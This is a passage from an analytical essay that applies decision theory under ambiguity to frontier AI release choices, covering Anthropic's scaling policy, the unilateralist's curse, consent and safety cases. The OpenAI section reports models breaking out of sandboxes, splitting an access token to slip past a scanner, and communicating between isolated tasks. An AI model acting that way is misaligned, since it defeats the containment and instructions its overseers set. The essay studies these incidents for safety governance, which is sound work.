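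By the time Anthropic decides on a release, however, the acceleration has already happened, and withholding will not undo it. The company could therefore be right that releasing is better than withholding even if it should never have entered the field, so an argument for a particular release does not justify the company's founding.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay deployment if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Williams and Freund explain that the promise always had an exception. The 2023 version allowed for an "extreme emergency," and the 2024 version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

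In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise. Its main reason was that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would determine how fast the field moved, and the more careful ones could no longer carry out their research on safety (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, 2026). The company added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models," Futurism reported.

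Ambiguous evidence about risk was another reason. Anthropic's models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that they pose little risk. But neither those tests nor a long laboratory trial has shown that the risk is high. Karnofsky once hoped that a developer reaching a danger threshold could persuade governments to act. He now expects a wide gap between the point where a developer can no longer show that a system is safe and the point where it can convince others that the system is dangerous. He thinks people would see a pause between those points as crying wolf.

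Karnofsky also argues that the promise distorted the company's judgment. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced a very costly pause, so staff felt enormous pressure to find that it hadn't. He doesn't think they made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it is at least as safe as they are. An April revision clarified that Anthropic may also pause in other cases, as it did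 in November.

In the terms of the example, Anthropic has promised to withhold a dangerous system when it has good evidence that *r* is low. The promise does not apply when the evidence about its rivals is unclear, so uncertainty favors going ahead, much as it does under Gamma-maximin when *r* could be anything.

### The critics and the company's reply

Most critics accept that the old promise was unworkable, but object that Anthropic made it and benefited from it. Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the company, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company as Odysseus was bound to the mast. He thinks the company was right to drop it, but that people should still hold the company to account for breaking its word. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of extinction from AI, said he had never trusted the policy. In the LessWrong discussion of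 *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter was astonished that so few people had mentioned the fortunes Anthropic's leaders stand to make.

Mowshowitz's worry about the future is more relevant to the argument. If a company always treats a rival's recklessness as a sufficient reason to proceed, it can excuse almost any risk, and saying so openly makes other companies less willing to hold back.

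Karnofsky replies that Anthropic has not said it will go ahead whatever the risk. If it does proceed with a dangerous system, it must publish a report comparing its safeguards with its competitors' and describing what it did to warn the public and seek regulation. He would not want the company to proceed if an industry-wide pause looked possible. He also thinks that rigid promises about a fast-changing technology often turn out to require the wrong thing.

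Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change but became more positive. They think honesty about constraints is better than a promise nobody would keep, although they expect that dropping the promise makes the release of unacceptably dangerous models more likely. They also describe a change of default, which seems more important than the wording. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could relax them if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. Two companies with the old policy would both hold back until one of them gave up, whereas two with the new policy could both go ahead while each waited for evidence that the other had become safer.

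### When every developer uses the argument

Suppose the rival reasons the same way and believes its own system is safer. Each company then concludes that it should release, whatever *p* is, though at most one of them can be right about being safer. If *p* is 0.25, the result is worth −150 or less, whereas it would have been worth 0 if both had held back. Neither company made an error in comparing its own release with the other's, but neither considered the option of both withholding.

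Even a modest chance of agreement changes the result. If the company has a probability *c* of persuading its rival to withhold too, withholding is worth (1 − *c*) × (31.2 − 960*p*). Once *c* exceeds about 0.28, release is no longer better than withholding on every distribution, and Gamma-maximin selects withholding. A developer who relies on the argument therefore needs to have tried hard to reach an agreement first.

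Karnofsky denies that today's race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would prefer mutual restraint to a race. He thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would see a pause by the leaders as an opportunity. If he is right, persuasion may fail, but governments could still enforce a rule on companies that would never agree to it.

By its own reasoning, Anthropic should therefore strongly advocate regulation. Williams and Freund complained in March that it was doing less than this reasoning requires. In June, Amodei called for mandatory outside testing of frontier models and for government power to block the release of those that pose unacceptable risks. A commenter on LessWrong argued that developers should go further and tell the public that a pause is possible and desirable, because political will depends partly on what developers say. This argument seems right, if incomplete,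 because a company that keeps saying nobody can stop the technology makes that claim somewhat more likely to be true.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even developers who care only about the common good can go wrong when each can act alone. Suppose several companies could each release the same kind of system. The true value of *p* is 0.135, which makes full release worth −35. Each company estimates *p* independently and releases if its estimate is below 0.10, and each has a 20 percent chance of releasing by mistake.

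| Number of companies | Probability that at least one releases |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 89% |

The most optimistic company decides whether the technology is released, and it has probably underestimated the risk. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse. They suggest that people in this position should be less willing to act alone than they would be if they relied only on their own judgment. If the five companies instead agreed to release only when a majority favored it, the probability of a mistaken release would fall from 67 percent to about 6 percent.

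Real companies read much of the same research and hire from the same pool of people, so their errors are not independent. That weakens the unilateralist's curse, but it also makes a majority vote less reliable. A company that is alone in wanting to release a technology still has reason to doubt its estimate, particularly if the others have seen similar test results.

The curse partly explains why *r* may be high. With enough developers, at least one is likely to be optimistic enough to release the technology even if release is a mistake, and more cautious companies can truthfully say that it is coming anyway. If their systems would replace the optimist's and do less harm, they may be right to follow. But they should not take the optimist's decision as evidence that the technology is safe, and stopping the first release, if they still can, is better than competing with it.

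## What can justify going ahead when both options are permitted

When maximality permits both releasing a system and withholding it, a company that releases it has not reasoned badly. But the people exposed to the danger may still ask why the company chose release, and it is a weak answer to say that nobody can prove the choice was wrong.

### Convincing others and being proved wrong

Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, distinguish two standards that a justification might have to meet. A choice is objectively rational if the person making it can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince that person that it is wrong. They note that "intersubjective" would be more accurate than "objective," since the first standard depends on what other people accept rather than on an independent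 truth.

They compare convincing someone to having a proof, which can draw on accepted facts, statistics, logic and principles of choice. Someone meets the objective standard for a particular preference if they have such a proof of it, and the subjective standard if all their preferences together lead to no contradiction.

In the model, objective rationality amounts to unanimity. One option is objectively at least as good as another if its expected value is at least as high on every distribution in the credal set. Subjective rationality amounts to Gamma-maximin. Two conditions connect them:

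- **Consistency:** people hold every preference that they can prove to others.
- **Caution:** if people cannot prove that an uncertain option is at least as good as a certain one, they do not prefer the uncertain option.

The release example shows why these conditions lead to the lower expectation. If *p*, the probability that the system is dangerous, lies between 0.02 and 0.08, full release is worth between 20 and 80. The company can prove that full release is at least as good as a certain payoff of 15, so consistency requires it to rank release at least as high. It cannot prove the same about a certain payoff of 25, so caution forbids it to prefer release to that payoff. The cutoff is exactly 20, the lower expectation of full release.

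Gilboa and colleagues regard consistency as essential but caution as a much more demanding assumption. Without caution, someone can complete their preferences using a smaller credal set, or even a single probability from the original set. Caution also favors options with certain outcomes, and inaction isn't always one of them. In the release example, the value of withholding is certain only because the company measures everything else against it. If a rival may release a system, the result of withholding is uncertain too, and caution does not specially favor it.

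A company that chooses full release may therefore meet both standards, one or neither.

| Evidence and conduct | Can the company convince others? | Can others prove it wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| *p* is between 0.02 and 0.08 | Yes | No |
| *p* is between 0.02 and 0.25, and the company always acts on 0.08 | No | Only if it accepts caution |
| *p* is between 0.02 and 0.25, and the company uses 0.08 for the release but 0.20 for its insurance | No | Yes, because its choices conflict |
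| *p* is between 0.15 and 0.25 | No | Yes, because withholding is better throughout |

The answers also depend on who the others are. Gilboa and colleagues treat which principles people find convincing as an empirical question, and they consider even what counts as hard evidence partly subjective, like the choice of significance level in statistics. The company's engineers may have test results that put *p* below 0.08, while outsiders who have not seen them can reasonably think it could be as high as 0.25. The company's evidence would then justify the release, but the company could not show this to the outsiders. Publishing the results, or letting outsiders repeat the tests, might solve this problem.

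More openness will not help in the second case, where everyone shares the same evidence and it supports no single answer. The company would need a further reason for its choice.

### Keeping the status quo

One possible reason is a default that applies when people prefer neither option. Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory* adds an "inertia assumption" to a theory in which people cannot rank every pair of options. Under this assumption, people accept an alternative only if they prefer it to the status quo. Much of the published version, *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), is about how to make the assumption precise and why it is rational.

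Inertia gives the company a definite answer once it has identified the status quo. If the status quo is that the system is not released, the company goes ahead with full release only if *p* is below 0.10 throughout the interval. If the status quo is a launch already scheduled for next month, the company cancels only if *p* is above 0.10 throughout. Because *p* could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.25, neither condition is met, so the company withholds the system in the first case and releases it in the second.

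Both descriptions fit ordinary usage. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status quo bias in decision making*, define the status quo as "doing nothing or maintaining one's current or previous decision." A company that has spent a year preparing a launch cannot do both, because maintaining its decision means launching. In their experiments, people chose the status quo disproportionately often, and data on the health and retirement plans of faculty members showed the same bias. Staff may therefore feel that a planned release needs no further defense because it is already planned.

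A default can still be worth following if it carries information. In *On Deciding When to Decide*, Gilboa and Wang (2017) give the example of an employee who does not know how much to pay into a pension. If the form's designers made the most common choice the default, the employee may do well to accept it, although many people copying each other can also settle on a bad choice. Similarly, a launch date is some evidence of safety if the people who set it had studied the risks, but not if they set it to match a rival's announcement. People have longer experience of the world without the system and know roughly how dangerous it is.

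That seems a fairly good reason to treat "not released" as the status quo. Another is that the company sets its own schedule. If a schedule could shift the burden of proof, any developer could make a release easier to justify by announcing a date.

Even with that settled, the order in which evidence arrives can change the outcome. Suppose early tests put *p* between 0.02 and 0.12. Limited release is then better than withholding on every distribution, so the company begins a limited release. New evidence later widens the interval to 0.02–0.25. Withdrawing the system is not better on every distribution, so the company leaves it in use. A second company that gets all the same evidence before it acts never begins a release. The two companies end up with the same evidence but act differently because the first acted before all of it had arrived.

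*The Learning Trap*, an essay about simulated agents who cannot compare their options, raises a different objection. Agents who always default to the status quo learn nothing, so their options stay incomparable. An agent who picks freely starts with 11 incomparable options and ends with one. This lost learning is a real drawback of inertia when mistakes are small and observable. It is a much weaker argument for releasing a system that might cause a catastrophe, and a developer can often learn by testing the system without releasing it. Inertia allows testing first if that is better than withholding on every distribution, as it can be when the test is good enough.

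### Setting aside the people one is clueless about

Another proposal changes whose interests count toward the decision. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) starts from the intuition that people should base their choices on the consequences they are not clueless about, and it "brackets" (sets aside) the rest.

Their main example is Mogensen's choice between two charities, one that distributes bednets against malaria and one that grants wishes to sick children. Bednets are worth 10 to a child who would otherwise catch malaria, and a wish is worth 1 to a sick child. Future generations get −100 if people deplete the world's resources and 50 if they don't. The probability of depletion is 0.3 if the donor pays for a wish, and somewhere from 0.3 to 0.8 if the donor pays for bednets, because saving lives may increase the population. Writing *d* for that uncertain probability,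 the totals are

Wish: 1 − 100 × 0.3 + 50 × 0.7 = 6

Bednets: 10 − 100*d* + 50(1 − *d*) = 60 − 150*d*,

so bednets are worth anything from −60 to 15. The range includes 6, and maximality permits either donation. If the donor sets future generations aside, bednets win by 10 to 1.

The numbers need a small correction. At *d* = 0.3 future generations do equally well with either donation, and at any higher value they do worse with bednets. By the paper's definition, an option that is sometimes worse and never better for someone is clearly worse for them, so the donor is not clueless about future generations. Letting *d* go as low as 0.2 fixes the example. Bednets are then worth from −60 to 30, future generations might do better or worse with them, and the intended conclusion follows.

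Bracketing comes in two versions. In the bottom-up version, the donor considers each beneficiary separately, keeps only those for whom one option is clearly better or the two are equally good, and adds up the effects on them. In the top-down version, the donor looks for the largest groups whose combined interests give a clear answer, and acts on that answer if the groups agree. Both versions favor bednets here.

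The two versions give different results in other cases. Suppose option A gives 1 to one person and 10 to one of two others, while option B gives 20 to whichever of those two would get nothing from A. Nobody knows which of the two would benefit from which option, but A is worth 11 in total and B is worth 20 either way. Under the bottom-up version, we set aside the other two people, because each might do better with either option, and choose A because it gives the first person 1. Under the top-down version, we consider all three people together and choose B. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version for this reason.

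*Bottom-Up Bracketing*, by the pseudonymous Impartial Partially (2026), defends the other version. According to the summary by one of the contest's judges in *Results*, the argument is that reasons to help come from individual people, and only the first person has a definite complaint about either choice. The judge found this fairly persuasive. It is hard to accept in the example, though, because the bottom-up version doesn't take into account that the other two people know A will give one of them 10 and B will give one of them 20.

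Both versions can also rank options in a circle. In the next case, an event has an unknown probability anywhere from 0 to 1.

| Option | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ann gets 2, Ben gets 2 | Ann gets 2, Ben gets 10 |
| B | Ann gets 1, Ben gets 20 | Ann gets 1, Ben gets 2 |
| C | Ann gets 0, Ben gets 10 | Ann gets 0, Ben gets 20 |

A beats B because A is better for Ann and it is unclear which is better for Ben. B beats C for the same reason. But C beats A because Ben clearly gains more from having C instead of A than Ann loses.

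Someone with such a ranking may accept a worse outcome for no benefit. Suppose they hold A and can either swap it for a slightly worse version of A or keep it. If they keep it, they can later swap it for B or, if they decline, for C. Reasoning backward, they would take C over A at the last step. The step before is therefore a choice between B and C, and they would take B. So the first choice is between the worse version of A and B. Ann is still better off with the worse version of A than with B, so they take it, although they could have kept A itself.

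Kollin and colleagues reply that people should discard any plan that requires choosing something clearly worse in total before applying bracketing to the rest. This rules out the worse version of A, since C is clearly better in total, and it also rules out keeping A to the end. Of the two plans left, bracketing favors the one that leads to B. The person no longer accepts a loss for no gain, but does act against bracketing's own ranking, which puts the worse version of A above B. The reply works for such trades, but Kollin and colleagues admit that it may not always recommend gathering information, even when that seems required. This is a serious gap for a developer deciding whether to run more tests.

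A bigger problem with bracketing is that it can remove a possible catastrophe from the decision to release an AI system exactly because the catastrophe's probability is ambiguous. Suppose full release is worth 10 to early users whether or not the system is dangerous, because they benefit before anything goes wrong. Everyone else gains 90 if it is safe and loses 910 if it is dangerous, so the totals are still 100 and −900. The effect on everyone else is worth 90 − 1000*p*, which ranges from 70 to −160. The company is clueless about this effect, so it sets the effect aside and releases the system for the sake of the early users.

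A small change reverses the result. If the release also leaves a group of illustrators 15 units worse off for certain, and everyone else gains that much more, the groups that still count lose 5 overall and the company withholds. In both cases, effects of 10 or 15 units determine the decision, even though hundreds of units are at stake.

The answer also depends on what counts as a beneficiary. Kollin and colleagues allow beneficiaries to be people, short episodes in people's lives, or regions of space and time. If they are whole people, an early user who might die in the catastrophe may gain or lose overall, so the company has to set that user aside too. If this is true of every user, nobody remains and bracketing gives no answer. If they are periods of time, the company can count the first good year and set aside everything later. But the company could hardly justify ignoring deaths to the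 people at risk by saying that it had counted years instead of people.

### Degrees of justification

The graded measure that Vinding proposed in the 2026 contest on the Effective Altruism Forum takes the catastrophe into account. Compared with withholding, full release has a degree of support of −0.30 and limited release −0.04. According to *Results*, Vinding recommends acting on the strategies that do best on such a measure, and suggested that research to improve the estimates is one of them.

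Maximality answers a yes-or-no question, whether someone should prefer one option to another, and one judge was unsure what it would mean for the answer to be "yes, to degree 0.3." This may be less of a problem than it sounds, because people often say that the case for a decision is strong or weak, and a company could use the degree to decide how much more evidence to seek before it acts.

Another judge thought that the bounds of real credal sets are too vague for anyone to tell even whether a degree is positive. The release example supports this worry for limited release but not for full release. If the upper bound of *p* falls from 0.25 to 0.24, the degree for limited release changes from slightly negative to slightly positive. The degree for full release stays negative until the upper bound falls to 0.18. The company therefore has a reasonably stable argument against full release, but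 the measure barely helps it choose between limited release and withholding.

The same judge would prefer to compare two options by the midpoint of the *difference* between them, so that background events affecting both cannot reverse the ranking. In the release example, this gives the same ranking as before, and the comparison between limited release and withholding is just as fragile.

Even if the degree of support for going ahead were clearly positive, a developer would still have to decide how much support is enough. Courts settle an unpaid debt on the balance of the evidence but require much stronger evidence before they send someone to prison. Similarly, a developer might act on slight support when it risks only its own money, but need much stronger support when it endangers strangers.

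### The company's own profit

If the evidence permits either option, perhaps the company may do what it wants. People choose careers by preference, and few would fault them for not proving that their choice was best for the world.

Profit already belongs in the 100 units that a safe release is worth, because gains to the company's owners and staff count like anyone else's. Counting them again would be a mistake. If the company had overlooked a few units of profit, adding them would not settle the choice, as the sweetening test showed. Profit can settle it only if the company is allowed to give its own interests extra weight.

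Suppose the company receives 40 of the 100 units if the system is safe. If it is dangerous, other people suffer 900 units of damage, and the company can pay 100 before it goes bankrupt. Its own expected gain from full release is

40(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 40 − 140*p*,

which is 37.2 at *p* = 0.02 and 5 at *p* = 0.25. Release is better for the company on every admissible distribution, although nobody can say whether it is better overall. The company would still profit in expectation if everyone knew that *p* was 0.25, when full release is worth −150 in total.

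Profit is therefore a poor reason to give other people, because the company would have the same reason for a release that was plainly wrong. It also gives the company a reason to avoid further tests when their results might move the whole interval for *p* above 0.10, because the company could then lose its permission to release. A person choosing between careers doesn't have a comparable problem, because they bear most of the consequences themselves.

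### Consent, compensation and public authorization

Each of these reasons leaves out the people who would bear the risk without having chosen it. One view is that they must consent, because a person has a claim against being endangered for someone else's benefit, and a good expected outcome overall does not cancel that claim. The claim seems stronger when the risk is ambiguous. A patient can accept a 2 percent risk from surgery knowing roughly what that means, but someone asked to accept a risk of "2 to 25 percent" may not know what they are agreeing to. Consent given after hearing only a reassuring best guess would not be properly informed.

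Requiring everyone's actual consent would go too far, since a single refusal could then block any new car, medicine or power station. People accept the danger from strangers' cars partly because most of them also benefit from driving, and partly because traffic laws limit the risk and accident statistics show how large it is. With a frontier AI release, many of the people at risk might gain little, and nobody has comparable statistics to show how large the risk is.

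Asking what people *would* accept does not settle the matter either. If everyone shared equally in the gains and losses of the release example, a hopeful person could reasonably accept the release and a cautious one refuse it. They would disagree for the same reasons that the decision rules lead to different choices.

Compensation avoids the need for unanimity by letting a developer go ahead if it pays for any harm it causes. This is feasible for fraud or lost income, but not for a catastrophe, where the victims may be dead and the damage may exceed everything the developer owns. In the example, 800 of the 900 units of damage would go unpaid. Compulsory insurance could cover those 800 units, but the expected payout ranges from 16 to 200 units depending on *p*. An insurer that priced for the worst admissible case would charge 200 units, five times the most the company could earn.

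Full liability could also make the company too cautious. If it had to bear all 900 units, its expected gain would be 40 − 940*p*, and it would release only when *p* was below about 0.043. If *p* was between 0.043 and 0.10, it would withhold a system that was good on balance, because 60 of the 100 units of benefit go to other people.

Public authorization looks more promising. A legislature or regulator can hear from people on both sides, see the test results, set conditions and refuse. Voters can remove those who decide badly. A regulator's approval would mean that someone other than the company had judged whether its reasons for going ahead were good enough, though it would not show that the system was safe. The main weakness is that governments answer only to their own citizens. The United States government represents about one in 25 of the world's people, but a catastrophe caused by a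 release it approved would also harm people in other countries.

The strongest objection to this is that withholding a system also exposes people to risks they have not chosen. If the system would have sped up medical research, some patients who could have lived will die. A rule that required the company to get consent from everyone affected by its choice would forbid both releasing the system and withholding it.

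Defenders of consent can answer that harming people differs from failing to help them. Patients normally have no right to a product that a company has not yet sold, but they do have a right not to be attacked with its help. This answer is reasonable for an ordinary product but weaker if the company holds something like a finished cure. It also gives less support to a government ban, which stops willing people from helping each other. In the release example, withholding forgoes up to 80 units and full release risks a loss of up to 150, so neither side can dismiss the other's concern. The objection defeats a simple requirement of consent, but it doesn't show that the company should be the one to weigh those risks. A public body can weigh both and has no profit at stake.

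### What polls show about consent

Surveys in the United States have repeatedly found that more people are worried about AI than excited by it, and that many think it is developing too fast. These findings are evidence against the suggestion, which developers sometimes make, that the public has already accepted AI by using it.

These answers do not amount to a refusal. Someone can think that AI is developing too fast and still want a particular system released, especially one that might help a sick relative. Pollsters usually ask about AI in general, and respondents seldom have to weigh a delay against its drawbacks. Respondents also cannot see the test results a developer would have. A majority in favor would be similarly limited as evidence of consent, since the majority cannot waive the minority's claims.

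Opinion also varies by region. In international surveys, people in Asia and Latin America tend to be more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. An American company that assumed the rest of the world shared American opinion would probably overestimate how many people want it to slow down. But if it cited enthusiasm abroad to justify going ahead, it would still be imposing the risk on other Americans, many of whom think AI is moving too fast.

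## Frontier AI release decisions under the three rules

AI developers have already faced decisions like the company's. None explained its choice in terms of credal sets, maximality or Gamma-maximin, so matching a decision to a rule requires interpretation. The choice itself is often weak evidence, because if an option is good enough, all three rules recommend it. The developer's stated reason is usually a better clue. A developer that adds a safeguard because it "cannot rule out" a danger is acting on the pessimistic end of its range of estimates, as Gamma-maximin recommends. One that acts on what it expects to happen is closer to using a best guess.

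### Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic had a new model, Claude Opus 4, ready for release. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and the company had released every earlier model under ASL-2. ASL-2 included training models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. ASL-3 added programs that check requests and answers in real time and block the harmful ones, as well as security controls to stop sophisticated criminals and terrorists from stealing the model's weights. Anthropic could release the model under ASL-2, release it under ASL-3 or hold it back.

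Anthropic knew that the model did clearly better than its predecessor on tests of dangerous capabilities, but it did not know whether the model had crossed the threshold at which its policy required ASL-3. It wrote that it "could not rule out the need" for the stricter standard and was adopting it as a precaution. *Activating ASL3 protections* gives a second reason, that the company could practice using the safeguards before it needed them. The policy required ASL-3 unless Anthropic had determined that a model was far enough below the threshold, so a gap in the evidence counted in favor of more protection.

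The release example shows how little the choice alone reveals. Suppose extra safeguards cost 5 units and cut the loss from a dangerous system from 900 to 100. Full release with them is worth

95(1 − *p*) − 105*p* = 95 − 200*p*,

compared with 100 − 1000*p* without them. The safeguards pay for themselves whenever *p* is above 0.00625, so every rule recommends them over an unprotected release throughout the company's interval. The rules disagree only if *p* might be lower still. If the interval started at 0, maximality would also permit release without the safeguards, while Gamma-maximin would still require them. Anthropic's wording suggests that it would have added them even then, which makes Gamma-maximin the closest match.

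The release itself rested on a different judgment, that the model did not need the next level up, ASL-4, which Anthropic said it had ruled out. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* objects that the company had not publicly defined ASL-4, although it had promised in 2023 to do so by the time it reached ASL-3. This objection is serious if the company was following anything like Gamma-maximin, because the upper bound on the danger then decides whether a release is acceptable. Outsiders could see why Anthropic had added safeguards, but they could not check its reasons for ruling out a higher level of danger.

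### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not release to the public. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to a small group of partners, including Amazon Web Services, so that they could secure their software. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) explains that Anthropic restricted access because the software industry needed time to prepare. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had never before published a model card, a document describing a model's capabilities and risks, without selling the model.

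It was harder to say how much general access would help attackers compared with defenders. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

The decision resembles limited release in the release example, which minimax regret selects, while Gamma-maximin selects withholding. But withholding Mythos Preview would not have been safe either, since other developers would probably have similar models before long and the flaws would still be there. Suppose the partners' repairs prevent 30 units of harm that neither withholding the system nor giving it to attackers and defenders at the same time would prevent. Limited release is then worth 60 − 230*p*.

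| Option | Expected value at *p* = 0.02 | at *p* = 0.10 | at *p* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 80 | 0 | −150 |
| Limited release, with repairs | 55.4 | 37 | 2.5 |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gamma-maximin and minimax regret both select limited release, and so does expected value for any best guess above about 0.052. Maximality rules out withholding but still permits full release. A developer could therefore have reached Anthropic's decision using almost any of these rules, and the important step was recognizing that withholding had its own dangers.

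In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. *Behold Mythos!* describes two versions. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with extra safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, which the company did not design to be safe for general use, went to selected partners. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, June 2026) explains that the safeguards on the public version sent some requests to a weaker model. The company admitted its precautions were imperfect.

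Between April and June, Anthropic might have learned that general access was less dangerous than it had feared, which would narrow the credal set. Or it might have built a new option, a version with better safeguards, while its uncertainty stayed the same. The second explanation seems to fit better, because the company kept the unprotected version restricted. But it did not publish a probability that the safeguards would fail, so outsiders cannot tell whether it accepted the general release because its best guess was favorable or because it found even a bad case tolerable.

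### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 were mostly about training and internal use, before the question of public release arose. They began with a model that could work on a problem for days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal test in which staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the sealed environment it ran in, and posted the results on the public site GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token, so the model split the token in two and reassembled it later.

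OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behavior. This was closer to unawareness than to ambiguity, since nobody can estimate a range for a failure they haven't thought to look for. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from the failures, and replayed some of the old situations with a better monitoring system before restoring limited access.

A larger pause followed in August. OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and preliminary evidence suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models for two weeks. The company kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models behaved as intended. It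 also applied its strictest security to Astra because the model might be critical, much as Anthropic had treated Claude Opus 4. OpenAI estimated that monitoring increased the computing power used by the monitored work by roughly 20 percent.

Anthropic paused some of its own training at about the same time (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) observed that both companies were slowing or staging some of their work but neither was stopping.

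OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet (OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*). Its options were to continue, to pause until it had strengthened its containment, or to abandon the models. OpenAI knew that the containment had failed once but not how many other ways out existed, and there turned out to be many. When it had its strongest models attack the new defenses, they escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet, and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated (OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*).

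In the release example, raising *p* by 0.001 lowers expected value by one unit. A pause that otherwise loses 2 units is therefore worthwhile if it lowers *p* by more than 0.002, and every rule would recommend it if the reduction were that large on every distribution. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its pause set it back against competitors. Even so, an eleven-day delay is a small loss if the danger is anything like what the company feared.

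The decision to resume could be better evidence of which rule OpenAI followed. Under Gamma-maximin, OpenAI should have restarted only if the worst admissible case for restarting was better than the worst admissible case for waiting longer. Someone using a best guess would have needed only to think the remaining risk worth taking. OpenAI described the defenses it had added but gave no figure or range for the remaining risk, so its decision is consistent with either rule.

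### Safety cases and the power of veto

During the pause, OpenAI published guidelines for "safety cases." *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organized argument, able to withstand challenge, that the risk of using a system in a particular setting is acceptable. Builders of aircraft and nuclear power stations have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed them as one way for AI developers to explain why they think their systems are safe enough.

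OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes the procedure. After the training team writes its case, another employee writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in it, and the team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the safety lead and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

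The veto can work like Gamma-maximin. Suppose each reviewer has a precise credence and approves the run only if its expected value is above that of stopping. The run then goes ahead only if every reviewer expects it to be better than stopping. When stopping is worth a fixed amount, Gamma-maximin gives the same answer if its credal set consists of the reviewers' credences.

A veto also reverses the unilateralist's curse, because the most pessimistic reviewer decides instead of the most optimistic. If three reviewers judge independently and each is wrong 20 percent of the time, they will approve only 0.8 percent of harmful runs, but they will also block about 49 percent of worthwhile ones. Colleagues' errors are even less likely to be independent than those of rival companies, so the share of harmful runs approved is probably much higher than 0.8 percent.

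OpenAI has also scrapped one release over safety concerns, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). This at least shows that a company in its position can realistically withhold a model.

### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold that applies if the company either observes that AI has accelerated progress in AI or expects it to. In an amended securities filing of November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

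The company could have waited until it observed the speed-up, though it already had some evidence of it. Five days earlier, METR, an independent evaluator with access to internal data, had published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI's help with research. It was still unclear how large the effect would become, and whether gains on well-specified tasks would carry over to research in general.

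The November decision looks like the Claude Opus 4 decision, since Anthropic accepted a stricter classification before it had proof in both cases. But the stated reasons differ. Someone who cannot rule out an event may think it quite unlikely, whereas someone who expects it normally thinks it more likely than not. The November decision therefore resembles acting on a best guess. It would also have satisfied Gamma-maximin, because anyone who acts when the bad end of a range is bad will also act when the middle is bad.

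Outsiders cannot take the analysis much further because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. That may be a good reason, but readers can see METR's conclusion and little of what supports it.

The loss matters more than it may seem. Suppose an evaluator has seen everything about the system in the release example and publishes only the conclusion that *p* is no higher than 0.08. A reader who fully trusts the evaluator and uses Gamma-maximin will favor full release. Another reader thinks the evaluator has between a 70 and a 95 percent chance of being right, and that *p* could otherwise be as high as 0.25. That reader's upper bound is

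0.7 × 0.08 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.131,

which makes full release worth −31 at worst and limited release very slightly negative. The second reader would withhold, although both readers use the same rule and have read the same page. People who object to a decision after a redacted report may simply have a wider credal set than the company's, for reasons the company created.

### Written rules for going ahead

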